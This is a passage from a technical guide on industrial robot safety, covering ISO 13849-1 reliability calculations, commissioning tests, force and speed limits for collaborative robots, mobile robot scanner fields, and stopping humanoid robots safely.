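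ISO 13849-1 bases the calculation on architecture, mean time to dangerous failure, diagnostic coverage and resistance to common-cause failures. Hauke and colleagues describe the 2015 edition, and the 2023 edition uses the same four factors.

The architecture is the circuit's structure. The standard sorts structures into categories, which have nothing to do with the stop categories:

| Category | Structure | Highest possible performance level |
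|---|---|---|
| B | Usually one channel, with suitable parts | b |
| 1 | Usually one channel, with parts proven in safety use | c |
| 2 | One channel with regular automatic tests | d |
| 3 | No single fault disables the safety function; the circuit detects some faults | e |
| 4 | As category 3, but the circuit detects faults in time or withstands several undetected ones | e |

In category 2, the tests should generally run at least 100 times as often as people need the safety function. If the driver trips the light curtain every 20 minutes, that means a test every 12 seconds. Electronics can test themselves that often, but opening a contactor every 12 seconds would keep stopping the robot. The standard also accepts a test at the moment someone trips the curtain, if the circuit can detect a fault and still stop the robot in time.

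The mean time to dangerous failure is an average for each channel, and it depends on how often the parts operate. Suppose a tenth of the contactors of one type fail dangerously within 1.3 million operations. The standard assumes a constant failure rate, so the mean is about ten times as high, or 13 million operations. The driver trips the curtain 18,000 times in a year of 6,000 operating hours, which gives a mean time of about 720 years. If the contactor operated every 20 seconds during those hours, the mean time would be only 12 years.

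A channel's mean time to dangerous failure counts as low from three to ten years, medium from 10 to 30 and high above 30. The calculation caps it at 100 years, or 2,500 in category 4, so that designers can't use very durable parts to make up for a poor architecture.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the circuit's own tests detect. Coverage below 60% counts as none, and 99% or more counts as high. When designers average the coverage of different parts, they give more weight to the less reliable parts.

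The standard uses a 100-point checklist to assess measures against common-cause failures. Separating the channels' signal paths is worth 15 points, for example, and using different technologies or designs is worth 20. Circuits in categories 2 to 4 need at least 65 points, and a partly implemented measure gets none.

Failures with a common cause can limit the PL that a two-channel circuit reaches. A single channel with a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years fails dangerously about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, so it reaches only PL c. Suppose two such channels monitor each other perfectly, but 10% of their failures have a cause that disables both. These shared failures alone occur about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is slightly too often for PL e. If the share is 2%, as the standard's method assumes for a circuit with 65 points, the rate falls to 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and PL e is possible.

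### A worked example from Siemens

Ding and colleagues reproduce the figures from a Siemens example of an emergency stop that cuts the power at once. Its designers divided the circuit into three parts and added up their rates of dangerous failure:

| Part | What it contains | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button with two monitored channels | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
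| Evaluation | Safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two monitored contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | About 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

The failure rates of the three parts are summed because the stop fails if any part fails. The total is less than a tenth of the highest rate allowed for PL e. Each part also meets PL e by itself, which is necessary because a chain cannot have a higher level than its lowest-rated part, whatever the total. The evaluation part accounts for about two-thirds of the total, so better contactors would hardly improve the result.

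Siemens also calculated the rates using IEC 62061, a parallel standard. The figure for the same two contactors rose to 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, about five times as high, while the figure for detection fell to about an eighth. The total was 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, which still meets PL e. The method is therefore good enough to choose a grade, but the second and third digits of each figure mean very little.

An integrator cannot copy these figures for a cell that uses different parts. Suppose the palletising cell's curtain, controller and contactors have dangerous failure rates of 4 × 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Each part meets PL d, but the total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ only reaches PL c. The Siemens chain ends at the contactors, so if a person could be under the raised palletising arm, the integrator must also account for the brakes that hold it up. Opening the contactors would not make a legged robot safe, because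 it would fall.

### Why a failure is not yet an injury

At the highest failure rate PL d allows, a safety function fails dangerously 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If 1,000 cells each run 6,000 hours a year, the expected number of dangerous failures is 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 × 6,000, or six a year. A failure can injure someone only if they enter the cell before anyone discovers it and the arm reaches them before they can get away.

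Suppose one in 20 entries past a failed gate interlock leads to an injury. If workers notice on the first entry that the robot has not stopped, leave at once and report it, the six failures cause 0.3 injuries a year, or about one every three years. If they instead enter 20 times before anyone repairs the interlock, each failure has a 64% chance of injuring someone, and the six failures injure about four people a year.

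Workers don't always get such a warning. Britain's Society of Operations Engineers (SOE) describes an engineer who opened an interlocked gate and entered a machine, which then restarted because the interlock had failed.

Periodic tests are also less useful for safety functions that people need often. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes functions needed at most once a year from those needed more often. If workers open a gate three times a shift and its interlock fails, someone will almost certainly rely on it before the next annual test. The gate therefore needs a circuit that detects its own faults. An emergency stop may go unused for years, so a periodic test is often the best chance of finding a fault in it.

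### Commissioning and periodic tests

OSHA recommends an acceptance test before the first start-up, using the site's own power, air and connected machines. The integrator performs the test and the employer verifies it. Besides opening the gate to check that the robot stops, the tester has to create faults deliberately, with nobody inside the cell, because a circuit with one dead channel would still pass the gate check.

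| Fault introduced | Expected result in the palletising cell |
|---|---|
| Disconnect one wire from the gate switch | The robot stops and does not reset |
| Bridge one channel of the gate switch, then open the gate | The other channel stops the robot, and the reset stays blocked |
| Disconnect a contactor's monitoring contact | The robot does not restart after its next stop |
| Unplug the safety network cable | The watchdog stops the robot |
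| Cut the main power while the arm holds a sack at full height | The arm stays up and the gripper keeps its hold |

Testers should write down the expected results before the test. Otherwise they can easily accept whatever the robot does, especially if it stops but then resets with the fault still present.

Stopping time should be measured under different conditions, because the brakes must absorb nine times as much energy from full speed as from a third of it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires robot makers to provide stopping data at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and reach. The requirement applies only to robots without a safety function that limits stopping time or distance. Even if the robot has such a function, the integrator should measure the total time from triggering the light curtain to the arm stopping, because the robot's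 limit does not include the curtain's delay.

The employer then has to repeat the tests. For contactors and relays that the system cannot test more often, Hauke and colleagues give a minimum test frequency of once a month for PL e and once a year for PL d in category 3. They prefer automatic tests because people skip manual ones through time pressure, poor organisation or laziness. SOE also finds that employers do not always check interlocks and emergency stops. A controller could prevent the next start when a test is overdue.

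The 2025 edition also includes requirements for generating the checksums that employers compare between these tests. A matching checksum shows only that the settings are probably unchanged. It does not detect an original speed limit that was too high or a light curtain that someone has moved, and protecting the safety controller from deliberate attack requires other defences. OSHA recommends keeping records of all tests, and these records also show gradual changes. For example, if the curtain is 928 millimetres from the hazard, the arm has 0.40 seconds to stop. A rise in stopping time from 0.30 to 0.33 and then 0.36 seconds suggests worn brakes while the arm is still within that limit.

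### The objection that the figures miss design errors

Critics can argue that these calculations focus on the wrong failures. A failure rate per hour makes sense for contacts that wear out at random, but a programming error is present from the start and has the same effect whenever the same conditions arise. Two channels that run the same faulty program will fail in the same way.

Evidence for this objection comes from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), which analyses accidents and near misses involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of 34 incidents:

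| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

About two-thirds of the causes were therefore present before normal operation began. But the sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, although HSE still considers its lessons valid. The incidents are sorted by stage of work rather than type of fault, so a welded contact in a circuit that should have had two contactors could count as poor design. The sample also leaves out accidents that well-designed circuits prevented. The percentages are good evidence that specification errors matter, but they do not show that random faults would be harmless if designers skipped the calculations.

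Software errors are another concern. Hauke and colleagues cite estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary programs and two or three in well-written ones. At the lower rate, a 2,000-line safety program would contain four to six errors. Many might never affect safety, but testing normal operation may not reveal the ones that do.

To claim a performance level under the standards, designers must achieve a low failure rate and also guard against systematic failures, which are caused by mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or use. They must write a specification before programming, test each module and the complete system against it, and control later changes. Hauke and colleagues recommend that somebody outside the project check the specification. Designers must also protect safety software from ordinary software so that, for instance, a change to the stacking program cannot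 overwrite the signal from the gate.

The requirements become stricter as the level rises. Standard industrial controllers that were not developed for safety cannot reach PL e, however good their calculated reliability. At PL c and PL d, designers can use them in two channels that use different technologies, which makes a single software error less likely to disable both channels.

This response is sensible, since nobody can calculate a meaningful hourly rate for forgetting a conveyor, but it leaves the calculated figure describing only part of the risk. With the Siemens values, random faults would disable one emergency stop about every 23 years across 1,000 cells that each run 6,000 hours a year. If the integrator of one cell left the conveyor out of the gate's safety function, workers there would be exposed to it every time they opened the gate.

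Once a circuit reaches the required level, further work on the specification and on later changes usually helps more than fitting more reliable parts. For example, if the company adds a second conveyor to the palletising cell, someone who did not design the change should compare the new layout with the list of safety functions, then open the gate and check that both conveyors stop.

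## Robots that share space with people

Some jobs need a person and a robot at the same workpiece. For example, a worker may clip cables into a car door while a robot drives the screws. A gate between them would have to open every few seconds. In such cases, the integrator lets the person stay near the moving robot and restricts the robot instead.

### Collaborative applications

Manufacturers sell light arms with rounded edges and force sensors as "collaborative robots", or cobots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 avoids the term. ISO explains that only an application can be developed and checked as collaborative, because the robot is just one part of it. An arm that is harmless with one payload may be dangerous with another. ISO gives the examples of a small hot metal bolt, which can injure someone, and a large box of paper tissues, which is harmless.

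A heavy industrial robot can also be part of a collaborative application if sensors slow and stop it before anyone reaches it. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, consider the older way of speaking about cobots dangerous in practice, because people who believe a cobot is safe by design may leave out other protection.

Most of the rules come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that the new edition absorbed. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new edition puts the calculation of separation distances in a binding annex and the contact limits in an informative one. The main text refers to those limits, so an integrator can hardly ignore them.

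OSHA suggests first asking whether people need to share the space. If the task doesn't require a person, or if the person and the robot don't have to work on the same part at the same time, a fence is usually simpler.

IBF Solutions lists three types of collaboration: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. In hand-guided control, the robot carries the weight while the worker steers. In OSHA's example, a worker guides a robot to pick up a heavy box and place it on a truck. The robot moves only while the worker holds down a control. This protects the worker, but a colleague on the far side of the box needs other protection.

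### Speed and separation monitoring

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows as a person approaches and stops before they can touch it while it is moving. At a fixed light curtain, the integrator measures the distance from the nearest point the robot can reach. Here the distance runs from the robot's present position, so it must also include the robot's own movement towards the person:

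S = K × (T<sub>r</sub> + T<sub>b</sub>) + v × T<sub>r</sub> + B + C + Z

K is the person's speed, v the robot's speed towards the person, T<sub>r</sub> the reaction time before braking begins, T<sub>b</sub> the braking time and B the braking distance. As with a light curtain, C is how far a person can reach in before being detected (here called the intrusion depth) and Z is the allowance for measurement errors, which now include errors in the robot's position.

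Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is moving at 1.0. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's braking distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
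| Intrusion depth and measurement uncertainty | Assumed | 0.30 m |
| Total | | 1.19 m |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the total distance. A faster reaction shortens the distance in two ways, because both the person and the robot move during the reaction time.

The same formula also gives the highest speed allowed at each distance. If this robot always brakes at the same rate, the limits are:

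| Distance to the person | Highest robot speed towards the person |
|---|---|
| 0.46 m or less | 0 |
| 0.80 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 1.19 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 2.00 m | 1.81 m/s |

Simple installations use a few zones instead of a continuous limit. OSHA describes robots that slow when someone enters an outer zone and stop when the person reaches an inner one. OSHA says a safety function must monitor the lower speed. If the system expected 0.5 metres per second but the robot were still moving at 1.0, the robot would have too little distance to stop safely.

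The method does not prevent all contact, since a person can still walk into a stationary arm. It also depends on the sensors detecting everyone, including a second person behind the first.

### Avoiding needless stops

The usual calculation assumes the person will walk straight at the robot until it stops. The robot therefore slows as much for a worker standing at a bench beside it, facing away, as for one about to walk into it.

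In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), Parma, Tonola and colleagues tried to reduce these stops by predicting where the person would go. They used a ceiling-mounted UR10e arm from Universal Robots. A camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a combined radar and camera sensor checked the person's position. The controller used the person's speed and acceleration to calculate how close the person and the robot would come if the robot braked immediately.

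A control barrier function is a formula whose value stays at or above zero as long as a system is safe. Here the value was the predicted minimum distance minus the required 0.25 metres. The controller searched 500 times a second for a movement that would keep the value from falling below zero.

The team tested two controllers of this kind. One could leave its planned path freely to avoid the person. The other could slow down, and could leave the path only within set limits. The baseline stayed on the path and followed the usual speed limit, with an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. With the team's settings, that limit kept the robot at a standstill whenever a person was within 0.49 metres. Each controller ran for 15,000 simulated seconds with the same recording of human movement:

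| Controller | Laps completed | Planned positions reached | Average share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Prediction, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% | Not applicable |
| Prediction, limited deviation | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |

The controller with limited deviation from the path took 19 seconds per lap, compared with about six minutes for the baseline. But it missed about one position in 14, which could mean a dropped or missing part on a packing line. Its average path error was 63% smaller than the other predictive controller's. The baseline had no path error because it never left the path.

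The speed gain is large enough to matter even if it is smaller in practice. Its size depends heavily on how often the recorded person came close to the robot, and recorded movements don't change when the robot swerves, as a real person's might.

The evidence on safety is weaker. In a test on the real robot, the distance sometimes fell below the required minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm could not reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance, which would bring back some of the stops. They also report that the software failed to find a solution within its two-millisecond limit in 0.0004% of cycles, which is about seven times an hour at 500 cycles per second. When this happened, the controller repeated its previous command. An integrator would still have to establish a performance level for the software and its sensors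 before relying on them in place of the usual speed limit.

### Power and force limiting

In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people while it is moving, but the contact must stay below limits for each part of the body. Some robots are too light and slow to exceed these limits. Others have joint sensors, along with safety functions that limit speed and force.

The limits depend on whether the person can move away. If a gripper presses a hand against a table, the hand is stuck and the force continues. The standard calls this quasi-static contact, and engineers commonly call it clamping. If the arm bumps someone's shoulder in open space, the shoulder gives way and the contact ends in less than half a second. This is transient contact, or free impact.

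DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) gives the limits that ISO/TS 15066 also uses. They include:

| Body part | Force, clamping | Force, free impact | Pressure, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |

A force of 140 newtons is roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object. For most of the body, the limits for free impact are twice those for clamping, but for the head and face they are no higher. Zanella et al. and Hartmann et al. both report that ISO 10218-2:2025 kept these limits.

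### From a force limit to a speed limit

A programmer can set a robot's speed more easily than the force of a future collision, so engineers convert force limits into speed limits. Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion from a simple model that treats the robot and the body part as two masses and the tissue between them as a spring.

The robot, with mass m<sub>R</sub>, strikes a body part of mass m<sub>H</sub> at speed v. The robot slows, the body part speeds up, and the spring compresses. The force is greatest when the two are moving at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, they have by then lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

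μ = m<sub>R</sub> × m<sub>H</sub> / (m<sub>R</sub> + m<sub>H</sub>)

The spring has stored this energy. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F / √(kμ)

The masses are effective masses, which describe how much of the body or robot takes part in the collision. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but ISO/TS 15066 gives it an effective mass of 2 kilograms because the upper arm and shoulder move with it. The specification uses 0.6 kilograms for a hand and 40 kilograms for the chest. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload.

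A robot with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an effective mass of 10 kilograms. DGUV gives a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand and 25 for the chest.

- For a free hand, μ is 0.566 kilograms, so v = 280 / √(75,000 × 0.566) = 1.36 metres per second.
- For a free chest, μ is 8 kilograms, so v = 280 / √(25,000 × 8) = 0.63 metres per second.

The hand is stiffer than the chest, but the robot may approach it faster because the hand is light and the impact pushes it aside.

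A trapped body part cannot move aside. It behaves like an infinitely heavy object, so μ equals the robot's full 10 kilograms, and the lower force limit applies:

| Body part | Free to move | Trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Chest | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |

Removing the surface that a hand could be trapped against would therefore let this robot move about eight times as fast at that point.

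Zanella and colleagues criticise how ISO/TS 15066 handles clamping. The specification lowers the force limit but still treats the body part as free to recoil. In this example, it would allow the robot to move at 0.68 metres per second near a hand. If the hand were trapped, the model predicts a force of about 590 newtons, over four times the limit. The criticism is sound, and an integrator should calculate with the full robot mass wherever a hand could be trapped.

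The formula for the robot's mass is also approximate, because the effective mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. For a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, the standard formula generally gave lower permitted speeds than a calculation for each posture. But if a posture's true effective mass is higher than the formula gives, the permitted speed would be too high. The model also treats the robot as a coasting mass, whereas real motors may keep pushing until the controller reacts.

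### What the limits mean for the choice of method

These limits rule out the method for many strong robots. Suppose the palletising robot has 400 kilograms of moving parts and carries a 20-kilogram sack. Its effective mass would be 220 kilograms, and it could approach a trapped chest at only 0.06 metres per second. At that speed, moving a sack three metres would take 50 seconds. Hartmann and colleagues expect that speed and separation monitoring, or a fence, will often remain the better choice for faster work.

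A light robot must also move much more slowly if the integrator does not know which part of the body it might hit. Zanella and colleagues calculated that the Panda could on average strike a person's chest at 1.55 metres per second if the chest was not trapped. The limit would be 0.10 metres per second if the integrator had to assume at all times that the robot might trap someone's face.

Many installations therefore combine the two methods. The robot runs at full speed while nobody is near and slows to a speed at which contact is permissible when someone approaches. The integrator has to provide the safety functions for both methods, including a person sensor that force limiting alone would not require.

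### Measuring force and pressure before use

Calculated speeds are only a starting point. The 2025 edition requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

DGUV's guidance begins with the risk assessment, which identifies where contact could happen, such as where someone might reach in by reflex, lean over to watch the work, or try to catch a falling part. The tester fixes a measuring device at one of these places, lets the robot run into it, and records the force and pressure at least 1,000 times a second. The device contains a spring and a layer of damping material that imitate human tissue.

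When a robot clamps part of a person's body, the lasting force must stay below the lower limit, but a brief peak at the start may reach the higher limit for free impact. The tester must switch off any speed or force limits that are not safety functions, or assume the worst values the robot could reach. Otherwise the robot might pass only because of a setting that a programmer could later change.

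DGUV rejects the application if either the force or the pressure exceeds its limit. If the force is too high, the integrator lowers the robot's speed or force setting. If the pressure is still too high after that, the tool needs a larger contact surface, padding or a more flexible gripper.

DGUV fixes the measuring device in place, even when it represents a body part that could move, to make the results repeatable. This also makes the test stricter. In the spring model, the 10-kilogram robot would reach 280 newtons at 0.32 metres per second against a fixed hand device, but only at 1.36 metres per second against a hand that can recoil. A test result can therefore disagree with a calculated limit even when neither contains a mistake.

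COVR, a European project on testing collaborative robots, published separate test procedures for collisions with fixed and movable objects. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021) checks force and pressure against limits such as those in ISO/TS 15066. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021) covers a body part that can move freely, and requires an instrument with human-like properties that records the highest pressure.

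The force measurements need to be repeated after a crash, a repair, or a change of program or parts. DGUV recommends inspecting the application every year because worn joints and brakes can change the forces. DGUV also requires a way for a trapped person to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes.

All this takes time and special equipment, which Hartmann and colleagues think could discourage companies from using collaborative applications where they don't really need them. They suggest that simulations could at least identify the worst contact points, so that testers would have fewer places to measure.

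### Where the limits come from

The first limits came from records of injuries. IFA's *Occupational safety at workplaces involving collaborative robots* (2010) describes how researchers analysed documented injuries, the mechanical loads that had caused them, and medical studies.

The current pressure limits come from a later study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small angular plunger against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and noted when the pressure became painful. According to DGUV, each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the participants began to feel pain at or below that limit.

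The force limits come instead from a review of 180 publications, in which IFA looked for forces that would cause less than a minor injury, the lowest grade on the scale that doctors use for accidents. The limits are doubled for free impact because two earlier publications found that people tolerate at least twice as much force in a brief impact.

### Objections to the limits

Critics object that 100 healthy adults cannot represent everyone at work. Some illnesses and medicines make people bruise easily, and setting the limits at the third quartile leaves little margin for people who are more sensitive than average. Defenders reply that the pressure limits mark the onset of pain, which comes before injury. ISO also restricts the standard to workplaces where only working adults are present, and DGUV asks employers to consider operators' health. This is a good answer to the charge that the limits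 permit injuries to typical workers, but contact within the limits may still hurt, and employers should tell workers this.

The Mainz researchers also applied the pressure slowly, while many collisions are sudden. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes two later projects with the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation that measured limits in actual impacts with blunt and semi-sharp objects. The results can be used to check the older estimates and the factor of two. The researchers sent them to the standards committees, but the 2025 edition still contains the old values. DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) also draws on these projects, so assessors can use the newer values in the meantime.

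Sharp tools are a harder problem. A blade edge 20 millimetres long and 0.1 millimetres wide has an area of 0.02 square centimetres. At 190 newtons per square centimetre, the lowest clamping limit for the hand, it would be allowed to press with only 3.8 newtons. Even a weak Class I robot could press 13 times as hard. A blade can also cut by sliding, which a pressing test cannot measure. The standard addresses these risks by requiring an assessment of the whole application, so the integrator has to cover the blade, turn it away from people or choose another method. In practice, this excludes many useful tools from power and force limiting.

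A larger contact area allows a robot to move faster only up to a point. Zanella and colleagues argue that doubling the area would allow twice the speed, because they treat the force limits as pressure limits for a contact area of about one square centimetre. It is safer to follow DGUV, which derives the force limits separately and applies them even to soft, padded surfaces, since a heavy blow can injure deeper tissue without much pressure on the skin. For the back of the hand, the force limit becomes the stricter one once the contact area exceeds about 0.74 square centimetres.

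The gap is greatest for the head and face. The table contains limits for them, but DGUV wants the layout to exclude contact with the head, even when people misuse the robot in foreseeable ways. If the integrator can't fully exclude this contact, they must minimize and measure it, and the robot must never touch sensitive areas such as the eyes or larynx. OSHA likewise advises preventing contact with the face, temples and throat.

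People lean over tables and bend down to pick things up, and DGUV lists both as foreseeable. An arm that passes at hip height beside a standing worker is at head height when the worker kneels. Integrators can use safety functions to keep the arm low over the table, point edges away from the operator, and fit a transparent screen in front of the face. These measures reduce the risk considerably, but if an arm must work at head height, a sensor that stops it before contact is a more convincing safeguard than a force limit. The 2025 edition now requires a specific assessment of contact with the head and face.

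### Wheeled mobile robots

Because a mobile robot moves around, it can endanger people who have nothing to do with its task. OSHA describes industrial mobile robots as machines that navigate a workplace on their own and carry no driver or passengers. Some have a robotic arm. In the American injury reports, accidents with mobile robots mainly caused broken bones in the legs and feet.

Most of these robots rely on laser scanners near the floor. The scanner's protective field has to be at least as long as the distance the robot needs to stop, so it grows with speed. Suppose a robot reacts in 0.2 seconds, brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, and needs a margin of 0.2 metres:

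| Robot speed | Stopping distance | Length of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.18 m | 0.38 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.53 m | 0.73 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.73 m | 1.93 m |

When a robot's speed doubles, the distance it covers during the reaction time also doubles, but its braking distance quadruples. A heavy load, a wet floor or a downward slope increases the braking distance further.

A field long enough for full speed would keep stopping the robot in narrow aisles, so the robot switches to shorter fields when it slows. The speed measurement is therefore part of the safety function. If a faulty wheel sensor reported 0.5 metres per second while the robot was moving at 2.0, the field would be about a metre and a half too short. When the robot turns, the field also has to cover the area it will swing into.

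The fields in the table are long enough only for a person who is standing still. If the robot is travelling at 1.0 metre per second, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second would cover another 1.39 metres while it stopped, so the field would have to be 2.12 metres long. Someone who steps out from behind a rack may enter the field too late for the robot to stop, however long the field is. At blind corners, slowing the robot or separating its route from the walkway works better than a longer field.

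An arm on the robot can extend beyond the scanner's field, or above it, so the integrator may have to keep the arm folded while the robot drives. The arm can also make the robot less stable. If the centre of mass is 0.6 metres high and 0.3 metres behind the front wheels, the robot starts to tip forward when it brakes at about 4.9 metres per second squared. If raising the arm lifts the centre of mass to one metre, this limit falls to 2.9. The robot must then brake more gently, which requires a lower speed or a longer scanner field.

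## Robots that fall when the power is cut

A stationary wheeled robot can lose power and stay where it is, but a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture. If a light curtain cut the power to a humanoid (a robot built roughly like a person) in mid-step, the robot would fall, possibly onto the person who triggered the curtain.

### Why the safe state needs power

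A palletising arm with its brakes on needs no electricity or software to stay safe. Ding and colleagues, who built the Siemens test cell with the humanoid, describe a legged robot's safe state as actively controlled. Its sensors, motors and balancing software must keep working while it stands, so a fault can make it fall even after it has stopped.

Joint brakes like those on a robot arm would not reliably keep a two-legged robot upright when the power is cut. A robot standing squarely on both feet with locked joints might stay up until someone bumped into it, but one whose joints locked in mid-stride would topple.

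Digit, a warehouse humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, was about 1.75 metres tall and weighed 64 kilograms, according to Tech Newsday's *Agility Robotics unveils human-shaped robots designed for warehouse work* (2023). If its centre of mass dropped 80 centimetres, the fall would release about 500 joules. One of the palletising cell's 20-kilogram sacks would have to fall two and a half metres to release the same energy.

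### Why a harder stop can cause a fall

A fixed arm is bolted to the floor, so it can brake hard without tipping over. A walking humanoid can slow down only by pushing against the floor with its feet, and if it brakes too hard it tips forward over its toes. Its stop therefore has to be as short as possible without making the robot lose its balance.

A simple model treats the robot as a weight on top of a stiff, very light leg. To come to rest, the robot needs a foot on the floor at least this far ahead of its centre of mass:

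x = v × √(h / g)

Here v is the walking speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose h is 0.9 metres and the foot on the floor reaches 10 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. At 0.3 metres per second, x is 9 centimetres and the robot can stop on that foot. At 0.5 metres per second, x is 15 centimetres, so the robot has to take another step.

How long a walking robot takes to stop depends on where it is in its stride. It can slow down at once if both feet are on the floor and one is well ahead. If the stop command arrives while a leg is swinging, the robot usually has to put that foot down in the right place first. Because a person may walk in at any point in the stride, Ding and colleagues say the separation distance must allow for the slower case.

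### The Siemens cell

The robot in the Siemens cell, a G1 from the Chinese maker Unitree, worked between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and the light curtain guarded the rest. The curtain and an emergency stop button sent signals to the certified safety controller, which commanded the robot by radio.

Engineers can rate every part up to that point with established methods. On the robot, however, an ordinary computer received the command and passed it to Unitree's walking software, which had to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. The computer and software do the job of the two monitored contactors in the Siemens emergency-stop example, but neither has a known rate of dangerous failure. Nobody can therefore assign a performance level to the stop function as a whole, however good the curtain and controller are.

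The team broke the response time down as follows:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms |
| Robot's computer handles the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, most of which the robot spends stopping, but the total can reach 1.27 seconds if the radio message is lost and the robot waits for the full limit. Their figure is close to the sum of the slowest times in the table, which is 1.12 seconds if the message takes 39 milliseconds.

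The robot stayed on its feet in all 12 of the communication trials described earlier, but its balancing software was working each time. The trials do not show what happens when that software crashes or a sensor in the robot fails.

The team planned 20 to 30 trials of each of eight scenarios, including a person walking in while the robot was walking or picking up a cube, but reports outcomes only for the loss of communication. It left the stopping distance at different speeds, the rate of nuisance trips and the effect of lost radio messages to a later study. The cell had only one robot, one task and one protected zone. The team states that it does not claim the complete system meets PL e.

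### How far away the curtain would have to be

Ding and colleagues do not publish a separation distance, but their worst-case time allows a rough calculation. The following figures are not theirs and assume a curtain with 30-millimetre resolution and a robot that walks towards the person at 0.5 metres per second, continues for 0.1 seconds and then slows evenly for one second.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
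|---|---|---|
| Person's walk until the robot stops | 1.6 × 1.1 | 1.76 m |
| Reach through the curtain | 8 × (30 − 14) mm | 0.13 m |
| Robot's own walk | 0.5 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 × 1.0 | 0.30 m |
| Total | | 2.19 m |

The distance the person walks is alone longer than the cell's shorter side. The palletising arm, which stops much sooner, needed only 0.77 metres behind the same type of curtain. In the 1.3 seconds that the slowest communication trial took, the person would walk 2.08 metres.

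These distances assume that the robot stays upright. Keeping people out of reach of a robot of Digit's height as it falls towards them adds at least 1.75 metres, bringing the distance to about 3.9 metres.

### Lowering the robot under control

A robot that sits or kneels before anyone gets close has a much shorter distance to fall. If the posture is stable, the robot can then switch off its motors, which gives it the passive safe state that it lacks when standing.

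Agility Robotics uses this approach in Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the robot steers around people, stands still or drops to its knees, depending on what its sensors detect. The evidence so far comes from the manufacturer, and a promotional video cannot show how often the robot fails to notice someone.

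Lowering also takes time. If a robot needed two seconds to kneel, a person could walk 3.2 metres before it finished, so the robot would have to detect people from farther away and would interrupt its work more often. A kneeling robot can also block an aisle. The balancing software still has to work until the robot is down, so lowering shortens the period in which a software fault can cause a fall but does not eliminate it.

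### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Some stops fail because they begin when the robot is in a state from which it cannot stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise these states so that the robot could stop itself before reaching one.

The researchers had a G1 robot carry an object from a conveyor cart to another area and put it down. To stop the robot, a separate controller brought it upright, with both feet on the floor and its arms in a set position. The researchers recorded the robot's state during the task, restarted a simulation from many of the recorded moments and triggered a stop each time. They labelled a state unsafe if the simulated robot fell or hit something, and trained the network to predict the label.

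Unsafe states were less common than safe ones, so the team sampled more densely where the network made the largest errors. With about 7,300 samples chosen this way, the network recognised 87.9% of unsafe states in simulation. A similar number of evenly spaced samples gave 78.3%.

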